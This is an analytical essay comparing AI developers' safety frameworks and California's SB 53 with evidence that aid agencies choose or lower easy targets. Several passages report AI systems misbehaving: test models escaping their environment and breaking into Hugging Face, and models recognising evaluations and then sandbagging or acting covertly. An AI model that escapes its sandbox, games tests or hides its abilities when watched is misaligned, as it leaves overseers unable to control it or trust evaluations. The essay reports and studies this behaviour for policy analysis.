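The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tried to hold OpenAI to its framework in September 2026. OpenAI had promised in May to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases gave no tiers. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking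 California's SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

A promise to assign a tier is about the easiest target possible, because the company can meet it by picking any tier. Even so, the missing tiers alerted outsiders to a missing assessment and gave them grounds for a legal complaint.

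An easy target can be informative when some organisations don't bother to meet it. Suppose there are 20 developers, 14 careful and 6 careless, and a law requires each to publish a framework. All the careful ones do so, but only two of the careless ones. Without knowing which developers had published, a reader would put the chance that any one of them was careless at 30%. For a developer that had published a framework, the chance would fall to 2 in 16, or 12.5%. A developer that had published nothing would certainly be careless.

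| Situation | Careful | Careless | Meet the target | Chance that one that met it is careless | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 14 | 6 | 16 | 12.5% | 0.45 bits |
| Later: careless developers hire someone to write a framework | 14 | 6 | 20 | 30% | 0 |
| Later: four careless developers reform | 18 | 2 | 20 | 10% | 0 |

In the first year, this easy target provides a good deal of information about which developers are careless, but it provides none once everyone meets it. The pass rate is 20 out of 20 in both of the last two rows, but the results for the public are very different. In one, the law has produced only paperwork, while in the other it has cut the number of careless developers from six to two, which is the purpose of a minimum standard.

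The real figures partly fit this pattern. Eight of the 20 companies that promised a framework had not published one by December 2025. That is informative, although some of the eight may have had no model advanced enough to need one. METR found that all twelve published frameworks had measures to limit the misuse of released models, some form of oversight, and a plan for updating the policy, so checking for any of these would not have distinguished one framework from another. Only eight set out conditions for halting a model's development, so that check would have separated some from others. Now that California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, publishing one is weaker evidence that a company is careful.

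The minimum requirement must therefore rise to stay informative. Aid agencies sometimes raised theirs. Britain's ministry, for instance, launched a major effort in the 1990s to improve its logframes. But a weak requirement can survive because it keeps out a stronger one. Gasper suggests that the simple American matrix appealed to agencies that might otherwise have had a stricter system imposed on them.

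California's law may soon get its first test of this. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, since it fell outside the state's disclosure rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Defenders of a low minimum hope for this kind of tightening. But a company that helps write the new minimum has the same reasons for caution as one that sets its own targets, and OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, limited to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

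### False reassurance

Even a test that catches a few dangerous models can do harm if people stop investigating models that pass. Suppose that, without any test, outsiders would investigate half of all new models and catch 80% of the dangerous ones they investigated, or 40% of dangerous models overall.

Now suppose every model takes the lenient test described earlier, which catches only 10% of dangerous models. If outsiders still investigate half the models that pass, the total caught rises to 46%. If they relax and investigate only 30%, the total falls to about 32%, and the public would have been safer without the test. The break-even point is about 42%, so a fairly small drop in investigations is enough to cancel the benefit. The stricter test catches 90% of dangerous models by itself, so it would be worth having even if nobody investigated the models that passed.

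Someone who knew how lenient the test was would have little reason to relax, since a pass barely lowers the chance that the model is dangerous. A pass creates false reassurance only when people overestimate the test or have jobs that let them stop checking once a pass is on file. Compliance reviews could make this problem worse if readers take "the company followed its framework" to mean "the model is safe".

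There is some evidence from aid that measurement can displace scrutiny, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. Gasper writes that the assumptions column can give planners "a pleasing though false sense of security", but this is a judgement rather than a finding. Alexius and Vähämäki found that officials often based their trust in a partner on its rules, reports and management systems, partly because that was easier to defend than trusting people they knew. They also describe a simpler problem, which is that officials who are busy with requirements don't have time to visit projects and meet partners, even if they know that the paperwork proves little.

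Scrapping a check does not guarantee that anyone will look more closely. The inexperienced officials at Sida replaced the old requirements with more requirements. And experienced staff often kept looking closely despite the paperwork, including a trade-union officer who travelled 135 days a year.

The evidence from AI is thinner still, and some of it points the other way. OpenAI's framework attracted scrutiny from the Midas Project that a company with no framework might have escaped. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive safety claims. The attorney general's office alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. If the state proves that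 OpenAI misled the public, that will show that a developer's assurances can be false, but not that regulators, customers or journalists looked less closely because of them.

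## The case that AI evaluations are uninformative for other reasons

Critics and defenders of reporting requirements both assume that the requirements shape what evaluations target. A third view is that the requirements hardly matter, because AI evaluations would be just as uninformative without them. The proposed reasons are that researchers don't yet know which results indicate danger, that competition makes companies reluctant to make binding commitments, or that models become too capable for the tests and learn to recognise them. If this view is right, better audit rules will achieve little without better science or a law that binds all competing developers.

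Much of the argument concerns Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 dropped the promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, have explained why.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

Anthropic (2026) had hoped that capability thresholds would also help it persuade governments and other developers to act, by giving it evidence when a model crossed one. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models came close to a threshold, and its evaluators could not tell whether they had crossed it.

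Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. But a model that knows a lot of biology might still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, so the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky says more than nine months after the company strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was real.

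This failure differs from that of an easy target, which flags almost no models. The quick biology tests flag nearly all the new ones, like the hair-trigger test described earlier, so a company that only wanted to pass would be unlikely to choose them. Anthropic also treated the doubtful result as a reason for caution and added the safeguards, which it says it could do at reasonable cost.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and says that they may disagree about what a good one looks like. That may be honest, but without a numerical target, a careless developer could claim to meet the standard with a weak argument.

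### Safetywashing and what followed

Researchers found a related weakness in safety tests before California or New York required developers to report anything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's scores on a dozen capability benchmarks into one number, then compared how the models ranked on that number with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

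MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capabilities. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The score is an easy target because the developer's next model will probably meet it anyway.

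Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. Models' headline scores on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. So the same benchmark can look like a capability test or not, depending on which figure a developer reports.

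A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have had a headline score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task a model completes, and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks test different things. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety improvements are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability more than general progress would predict. The findings in *Safetywashing* are therefore a poor guide to any particular safety test in use today, although its method is still a good way to check one.

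### Rivals who may not stop

The rest of Anthropic's explanation is that too few others acted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, but the US government turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could implement the safeguards for its current models by itself. It doubted it could do so for later models, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

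Version 3.4 describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Quartz (2026), the company argued in June that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop together, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

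Karnofsky, by contrast, does not think the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which every side would be better off if all of them held back. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also says politics was not his main reason for the rewrite. Promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right, and a company may end up spending heavily on a measure that does little for safety.

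Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its promise before it faced the dilemma. Since then, developers have slowed down without waiting for everyone else. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, making it the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news, though a single rise is weak evidence that restraint costs a developer nothing.

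These pauses count against the claim that no company can risk slowing down. They fit a narrower claim, that companies will slow down when they choose to but won't commit in advance to doing so in response to a test result. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He lists voluntary steps the company has taken and asks for legislation that would also cover its rivals.

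Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards. When job candidates turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. This presumably works best for practices that candidates notice and admire, which may not include a strict pass mark on a biology test.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the highest result achieved and their scores are too close to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this.

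One study found no significant association between how often benchmarks appeared in developers' technical reports and how saturated they were. This is mild evidence against the view that reporting makes evaluations uninformative. But developers want high scores on most of these benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence about tests on which a low score is convenient for them.

Saturation makes it hard to show that a model is safe, and a dangerous model can look safe if it recognizes that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI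 and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

A model that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test, or hide an ability by deliberately underperforming. It may also behave worse, because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. If 60% of dangerous models recognise the stricter test from earlier and pass it as often as safe ones do, dangerous models pass 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the time. A pass then cuts the chance of danger from 20% to only 14%, instead of 3%, so the test loses most of its value as evidence even though nobody chose an easier target.

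Researchers haven't settled whether real models behave like this. Li and colleagues asked their models to look for tests, so their results don't show that a model would do so unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

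Reading a model's responses won't settle whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of it. They also note that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

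### What supports the compliance explanation

Anthropic and Karnofsky give science, competition and bad design as reasons, but parts of their accounts fit the critics' argument better. Anthropic says it could have defined the safeguards for more capable models so that "compliance [was] easy to achieve". It had that option because it wrote its own target, and says it declined because this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

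Karnofsky's testimony is more direct. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He describes great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He was also arguing for rewriting the policy, and the pressure helped his case, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Still, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

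This pressure came from a commitment Anthropic had imposed on itself, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. His account therefore supports the premise that people bias their judgement when a bad result would have serious consequences, but it gives much less support to the claim that laws or auditors were responsible.

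He also describes a security standard for current models whose difficulty depended on how staff interpreted it. Some thought it covered theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he considers an unrealistic standard to meet in the time available. Others thought it excluded those employees, and he thinks the company would probably have met that version even without one of the main measures it built for the purpose.

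Version 3 replaced some of the old promises with public goals meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable". These are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. It had earlier expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. One early finish can't show whether the goal was easy, but if Anthropic met nearly every goal in which it had expressed moderate confidence, readers would have reason to suspect that it was choosing easy ones.

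Anthropic also addresses its legal obligations in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. It says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks, but a company that kept two sets of books, like Hersoug's NGOs, could use the same arrangement.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they don't predict all the same things.

| What to look at | Compliance pressure | Immature science | Competition | Saturation and recognition |
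|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run privately | More demanding than the published ones | No better than the published ones | No clear prediction | Weakened in the same way |
| When wording loosens | As commitments become enforceable | After a test proves ambiguous | After rivals release models or loosen their own promises | No clear prediction |
| What loosens | Whatever an outsider could check | Exact numbers and pass marks | Promises that cost time or sales | No clear prediction |
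| Scores near the pass line | Bunched just inside it | On both sides of it | No clear prediction | At the ceiling, or lower when a model notices the test |

The first row best distinguishes compliance pressure from immature science. If a developer's engineers rely on a harder biology test than the one in its system card, the developer can't blame the state of the science for the weakness of the published test. It might have an innocent reason for keeping the harder test private, such as withholding details that could help someone make a weapon, but it could still show the test to a regulator.

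Timing is easier to observe but also easier to misread. Version 3 appeared eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it seems less likely to have been a response to the law given when Karnofsky started work on it. Timing can also mislead about whether competition caused a policy change. If rivals released important models at random, once every three weeks on average, about 76% of policy changes would fall within 30 days after a release even if the two were unrelated. To show that competition leads companies to loosen their policies, a researcher would have to find that loosening follows rivals' releases more often than that.

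Which commitments a company loosens may therefore reveal more than when it loosens them. Competition should make a company drop the promises that most hold it back and keep the rest. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on risk. This fits competition well, whereas compliance pressure alone would not lead a company to volunteer more reports. The reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself, however.

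Bunching of scores just inside a pass line would, if found, be strong evidence that a developer had adjusted its results. Suppose eight models score within a few points of the line, and each is equally likely to land on either side. The chance that all eight pass is 1 in 256. A developer could produce that pattern by cutting back on elicitation whenever a score came out too high. But it would have no need to if it had set an easy target, because its models would score far inside the line. A lack of bunching therefore clears a developer of adjusting its results but doesn't show whether the line was demanding.

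### How the causes can act together

Compliance pressure can influence evaluations more easily when the science is immature. If researchers agree on what score is dangerous, a developer has to justify setting its pass mark elsewhere, but without that agreement it can choose whichever of several defensible tests and metrics suits it. This can happen without bad faith, because staff facing an ambiguous result may find one reading more convincing when they know the other would halt the company's work.

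Anthropic's choices fit this account, though they don't prove it. The company assumed the worst and added safeguards when the biology results were ambiguous and the safeguards were manageable, but it removed its commitment to pause when it expected ambiguity at thresholds that could have forced one. Immature science can explain the ambiguity in both cases, but the difference in Anthropic's response probably has more to do with how burdensome each measure would be. Competition adds to that burden, since a delay matters more when a rival is about to release a model.

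Reporting rules could also make models more likely to recognize that they are being tested. A regulator that wants to compare results from year to year has a reason to keep the same test, which gives descriptions of it more time to reach training data. A developer that benefits from low scores has little reason to check whether its models recognized the test.

Competition can also make the science look less mature than it is. Anthropic's laboratory trial lost much of its value because better models arrived before studies like it could finish. If new models had come out two years apart, the trial could have informed a decision about the model it tested.

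## Evidence from development aid: do organisations choose easier targets?

AI safety frameworks are still too few and too new for a statistical test of these explanations. In development aid, researchers can compare the planned results of hundreds of projects with the actual results, and sometimes with what remained years later.

### Targets in the World Bank's environment projects

Buch and colleagues' model predicts that governments dependent on aid will choose the laboratory. They tested this prediction on 250 World Bank projects that finished between 2003 and 2009 and devoted more than a tenth of their financing to strengthening environmental institutions. They extracted 826 targets, about 3.3 per project, from evaluations written after the projects ended. Three assistants independently classified every target as form, action or function. All three agreed on 72% of the targets, and one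 of the researchers decided the rest.

The laboratory example has a real counterpart in these data. One target in two Indian projects was whether the Maharashtra state pollution control board had a laboratory. The table gives other examples, with the share of each kind of target that governments met by the end of the project and the share that lasted afterwards.

| Kind of target | Number | Example | Met by the end | Lasted |
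|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 285 | Ghana's environment agency has offices in all ten regions | 76% | 97% |
| Action | 161 | Argentina regularly updates its inventory of forests | 77% | 95% |
| Function | 380 | Share of its water that Senegal's water company cannot account for | 70% | 59% |

Function targets made up 46% of the total, so these projects still set many targets for results rather than for things such as laboratories. The critics' argument better predicts which governments chose which targets. The World Bank lends through two main channels. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, and it allocates them partly according to how well a country's projects meet their targets. The other channel lends on less generous terms to richer or more creditworthy countries, and usually doesn't tie lending to targets in this way. A government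 that relies on IDA therefore gains from meeting almost any target.

Targets in projects financed wholly by IDA were about 20 percentage points less likely to be function targets than those in projects with no IDA money. In the statistical model, IDA financing multiplies the odds of a function target by about 0.46, which would turn a 50% chance into 31%. Buch and colleagues found differences of similar size when they replaced project financing with IDA's share of the Bank's lending to a country, income per person, or the Bank's income categories. They used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-sided tests, the results for IDA's share of lending and for income per person fall just short of significance.

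Buch and colleagues then tested the models on 454 targets they had not used to build them. These came from 79 projects that the Bank approved between 2009 and 2011, and the models were not adjusted for the new data. All four models did better than guessing. Aid dependence was the second most useful predictor, after whether the Bank's environment board had reviewed the project, and no other variable helped. This makes it less likely that the models fit the first set of projects only by chance.

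The 454 new targets also came from a different kind of document, the plans that the Bank considered before approving projects. The first 826 came from evaluations written after projects ended, by which time someone could have replaced a difficult target with an easier one. If the same pattern appears in both, governments and Bank staff must have been choosing different kinds of target from the start.

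Buch and colleagues published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2017 with its main argument unchanged. In *Why international aid so often falls short and sometimes makes things worse*, an article for a general audience, Parks, Buntaine and Buch urged USAID and its overseers to end the "pick-an-easy-target-and-call-it-success" charade. They thereby extended the finding to an agency whose projects they had not studied.

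### What the World Bank data leave open

Buch and colleagues checked whether poor countries choose laboratories simply because they still lack them. They recorded whether each country had an environment ministry and whether it was more than five years old. In another version they used national environmental laws. Neither made much difference to the results. But these are rough measures, since a country can have a ministry for decades without a working laboratory. It would have been better to record whether each agency already had what its target required.

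A bigger problem is that every measure of aid dependence in the study is also a measure of poverty. Poor governments may choose form targets because donors reward them for meeting any target, as in the model, or because they and the Bank's staff doubt that a weak agency can deliver results. Income from oil and minerals could help separate these explanations, because it gives a government its own money without necessarily making its agencies more capable. In the first set of projects, countries with more of this income chose more function targets, as the model predicts. In the second set, the relationship disappeared, and predictions usually improved when the researchers left resource income out. They concluded that the original result was probably an accident of the sample or the statistical model. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that poorer countries choose more form targets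 than it does about why they choose them.

The kind of project mattered even more than aid dependence. If a project otherwise had a 50% chance of a function target, review by the environment board, which indicates an explicitly environmental purpose, would lower that chance to about 18%. Buch and colleagues expected an effect like this because borrowers often want such projects less than donors do, and so have more reason to act for the sake of appearances. The difference may also reflect how easily results can be measured. Water companies already have meters and bills, which make lost water easy to measure, while a project to protect a forest may have no comparable number.

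All these projects had to have targets that someone could observe, so the study can't compare them with projects that had no reporting requirement. The nearest substitute is to look at change over time, because pressure on donors to show results was growing over this period. If that pressure encouraged easy targets, function targets should have become rarer. The estimated trend is almost exactly zero, but this is only weak evidence against the critics. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in the odds of a function target, over ten years, as large as the one found with IDA financing.

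The success rates also fit poorly with the critics' argument. Governments missed about a quarter of the form targets, which critics assumed were easy, and missed function targets only six percentage points more often. After allowing for differences between projects and countries, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the two kinds of target were equally hard. A stricter comparison within 81 projects found a larger gap, but of only borderline statistical significance.

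The gap may be small partly because Buch and colleagues classified targets by what they measured, not by how ambitious they were. A water company that loses 40% of its water could promise to cut that to 39%. They would count this as a function target, although the company could meet it with almost no effort.

The gap is much larger after projects end. In early 2013 the researchers searched government websites, NGO reports and the news for later values of the same indicators, and found them for 347 targets, about 42% of the total. Almost all the form targets had lasted, compared with only 59% of the function targets. The gap was nearly the same between targets within the same project, so it isn't just because weaker countries chose different targets. The researchers acknowledge that failures may be harder to trace, which may explain part of the gap.

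These figures allow a rough calculation of how much we can learn about a project's results from knowing that its laboratory is still open. Suppose that the percentages for form and function targets describe the same projects. Without any other information, the chance that a project's results have faded is 41%. If the laboratory is still open, the chance is between 39% and 42%, however the successes and failures on the two targets overlap. Knowing that the laboratory is open barely changes the estimate because nearly every laboratory is.

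The same calculation for the end of the project is much less conclusive. A project has a 30% chance of having missed its function target, and learning that it met its form target could leave that chance anywhere from 8% to 39%. So the World Bank data give good reason to think that a surviving institution is poor evidence of lasting results, but they don't establish that a newly opened laboratory was poor evidence of results at the time.

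### How Britain's targets moved after approval

British aid officials at first worried that their targets were too hard. According to DFID's *Reviewing and Scoring Projects* (2011), reviewers considered only 15% of projects likely to achieve both their outputs and their outcome (called the purpose in older logframes) completely. DFID concluded that either its projects were underperforming or it was "setting the 'bar' too high" when it designed them. Complete success is a demanding standard, and many of the other projects may have come close. Still, if teams had been choosing targets they were sure to meet, the figure should have been far higher.

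From January 2012, DFID's reviewers compared a project's results for the year with what the team had expected to achieve, instead of judging how likely the project was to succeed eventually. DFID's reminder to staff to plan for results they expected was part of this change. Annual reviews would score the outputs and discuss the outcome, but reviewers would not score the outcome until the project ended. DFID also asked reviewers to reconsider whether the outputs would lead to the outcome, so that they would do more than tick off targets.

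Six years later, ICAI's 2018 review of 24 programmes, *DFID’s approach to value for money in programme and portfolio management*, found that staff still felt they had to promise a lot to win approval. Teams often revised their targets after the first year, and ICAI saw evidence that the revisions corrected for optimism about how much a programme could achieve and how quickly.

A team might win approval by promising to train 10,000 farmers, then find after a year that it will manage only 6,000. The programme will get a poor score unless the team cuts the target to 6,000, which it can expect to meet. The lower figure may be an honest forecast, but it is an easy target because the team already knows roughly what it will deliver. A good score will therefore show little beyond the accuracy of that forecast.

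The cut may also undermine the case for spending the money. When DFID approved a programme to train workers in Pakistan, it estimated that the quantifiable benefits would be 1.57 times the costs. If a programme with that ratio had to cut its results by more than about 36% without saving money, its costs would exceed those benefits. ICAI found no rule requiring anyone to check whether the original economic case still held after a cut.

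Not every figure at approval was ambitious. DFID assumed that at least 35% of the Pakistani trainees would find work, although an earlier programme had achieved 67%. That may be sensible caution in an economic appraisal, but 35% would have made a very easy target.

DFID combined its annual scores into a Portfolio Quality Index, on which a country office scored 100% if all its programmes delivered exactly the outputs they had promised. When Uganda's score fell below average, the office took several steps to raise it, including making sure its targets were realistic. Nigeria's score was high, and headquarters worried that the targets were too easy. The Nigeria office then required teams to support high scores with extra evidence about outcomes.

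The Ugandan response followed DFID's own advice, and the Nigerian one shows that headquarters knew a high score could mean an easy target. But if offices lower their targets when scores are poor and face questions when scores are high, the index will tend to stay near 100 however well the programmes perform. For DFID as a whole, the index rose from 102.9 to 104.3 over the four quarters to June 2017, but nobody could tell from those figures whether programmes had improved or targets had fallen.

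Britain's Cabinet Office told ICAI that its own statistical analysis gave reason to doubt the scores of underperforming programmes. ICAI also found that eight of the 24 programmes were not tracking their value-for-money indicators as planned. But it found eight cases in which DFID had closed part of a programme because that part was performing badly, so managers were still learning something from monitoring and acting on it.

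ICAI recommended that the annual score reflect whether a programme was likely to achieve its intended outcomes cost-effectively, and that DFID control changes to targets more tightly. DFID only partly agreed, according to ICAI's follow-up (2019). DFID decided against scoring outcomes every year because it might have no objective basis for doing so early in a programme, and because it feared that teams would choose easily achievable outcomes and neglect long-term aims. It thus accepted the critics' argument and used it to reject one of the obvious remedies. DFID had an interest in keeping the existing system, but its concern is reasonable, since the water company with a target of losing 39% of its water would score well on outcomes.

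DFID instead asked reviewers to look more closely at whether programmes were on track to achieve their outcomes. It added a page to the logframe that recorded every change to a target, and told staff that "ideally" they should not change one within six months of a review unless the head of department agreed. The time limit would not have stopped the pattern ICAI had found, since a team could still cut its target soon after one annual review, more than six months before the next. The record of changes was probably more useful, because it let a reader see that a target had been cut from 10,000 farmers to 6,000.

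ICAI considered this a fair response. It checked 14 new reviews from Pakistan, Malawi and Nigeria and found their analysis generally adequate. In two cases DFID had ordered a new cost-benefit analysis because circumstances had changed. But ICAI still thought DFID held its contractors to account mainly for outputs, and the follow-up contains no figures on whether teams were cutting their targets less often.

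### Does tight control make aid work worse?

Easy or shifting targets could leave donors badly informed without harming the projects themselves. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, looked for harm by comparing 9,312 projects, from a database of more than 14,000, that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Honig argues that agencies with insecure political support control their field staff tightly to produce results they can report, which gives staff less reason to learn about local conditions and less freedom to act on what they know. These limits should matter most where conditions change quickly.

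Agencies or their evaluators had rated each project from 1 to 6, with an average of 4.3. Honig gave every agency an autonomy score between 0 and 1, using surveys of donors and recipient countries. The score combines how secure the agency's political position is with how willing it is to give up control. To measure unpredictability, he used an index of state fragility that runs from 0 to 25 in his data. The main result is:

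change in rating per point of fragility = −0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

For the least autonomous agency in the sample, with an autonomy score of 0.56, the project rating falls by about 0.055 for each additional point of fragility. Nigeria was ten points more fragile than Armenia in 2014, so the model predicts that this agency's projects would be rated about 0.55 lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, or roughly half the standard deviation of all ratings. For the most autonomous agency, with a score of 0.80, the predicted drop for the same difference in fragility is only 0.06.

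Honig thinks tight control may well be the better strategy in predictable countries, or for work where following precise instructions gives the best results. ICAI similarly distinguishes vaccination, where buying and distributing vaccines efficiently may be enough assurance, from helping communities adapt to climate change, where a programme has to experiment. This is plausible, but Honig's main results don't show that tight control helps anywhere. Agencies may score equally successful projects differently, so he could compare each agency only with itself. He found that project ratings fall more at tightly controlled agencies as countries become less stable, but this can't show which agencies do better in a stable country.

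One of Honig's case studies gives a reason for doubt. In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID both tried to improve how South African municipalities were run, in what Honig considers a fairly predictable setting. USAID sent trainers for sessions of up to a day and counted the people who attended, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". The figures were genuine, but members of the team thought the training achieved little. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the specific goals they reported on. Honig judges that DFID's project did substantially better than USAID's, though it was not an overwhelming success.

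DFID's advisers had more say over their own goals than USAID's trainers did, so the critics' first premise implies that they should have had easier targets. The targets may have differed because USAID staff felt under siege from Congress and needed numbers to defend themselves, while DFID had steadier political support. If so, letting people choose their own targets is less dangerous than punishing them for missing those targets. However, the comparison relies on interviews, and the projects differed in other ways. For example, an adviser who stays for two years gives a municipality far more help than a trainer who visits for a day.

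The statistical results are also limited because the thousands of projects come from only nine agencies, each with a single autonomy score for the whole period. USAID, the subject of many complaints about reporting, is not among the nine. Its score of 0.36 is far below the range in the sample, and the sample includes none of the ten least autonomous agencies that Honig scored. The autonomy scores also measure political security and control in general, so they can't isolate the effect of targets.

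Agencies also supplied the ratings, and autonomous agencies might have inflated theirs most in the countries where checking is hardest. But Honig's main result hardly changed when he accounted for whether project staff, an internal evaluation office or outside contractors had done the rating. He also found no sign that autonomous agencies had picked their countries or sectors differently. If tightly controlled agencies set themselves easier objectives in fragile countries, and evaluators judged projects partly against those objectives, the true decline in performance would be steeper than the decline in ratings.

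### Easy from the start, or lowered later

The critics might mean that organisations choose targets they are sure to meet from the outset, or that they set ambitious targets and lower them later. The evidence supports the first reading for what a target measures and the second for how high it is set. Governments and donors seem to choose what to measure before a project begins, and poorer countries more often choose to measure form. The level of the target seems to start out ambitious and fall once the money is secure.

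The evidence goes against the literal claim that targets are easy from the start. Governments missed about a quarter of their form targets in World Bank projects, and DFID expected complete success from only 15% of its own projects. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that governments dependent on aid more often choose targets that reveal little about lasting results, though poverty may explain this as well as the rewards for reporting success do.

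The British evidence fits better with the claim that teams lower targets later, but it comes from one agency, and ICAI could not always tell an honest correction from an attempt to improve a score. The World Bank data do not show how common the practice is elsewhere, because Buch and colleagues took planned targets from one set of projects and final targets from another, and so could not see whether individual targets changed. A better test would track the same targets from approval to final evaluation and record how many fell, by how much, and whether the cuts clustered before reviews.

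The two processes can also happen in the same project. A donor approves a plan for ten laboratories, the agency builds six and cuts its target to six, and the final report records complete success. Comparing the report with the original plan would reveal the four missing laboratories, but it would not show anything about air quality.

The British experience suggests that the critics overlook the need to win approval. DFID's teams had a reason to promise more before they got the money and less once reviewers began to score them. AI developers don't need a donor's money, but they had governments, recruits and the public to impress when they wrote their first frameworks. The laws that can punish them for breaking their own promises came later. If developers behave like DFID's teams, their early frameworks will contain more demanding commitments than the later versions.

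## Have the commitments in AI safety frameworks become easier to meet?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to look for commitments that shrank as DFID's targets did, because the company has revised it often and logs the changes. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and had issued nine by December 2026, when it still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

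A company can make a safety commitment easier to meet by promising weaker safeguards for models that cross a capability threshold, or by moving the threshold so that fewer models cross it. The second change is harder to notice because the promised safeguards look as strict as before.

### Anthropic's early revisions

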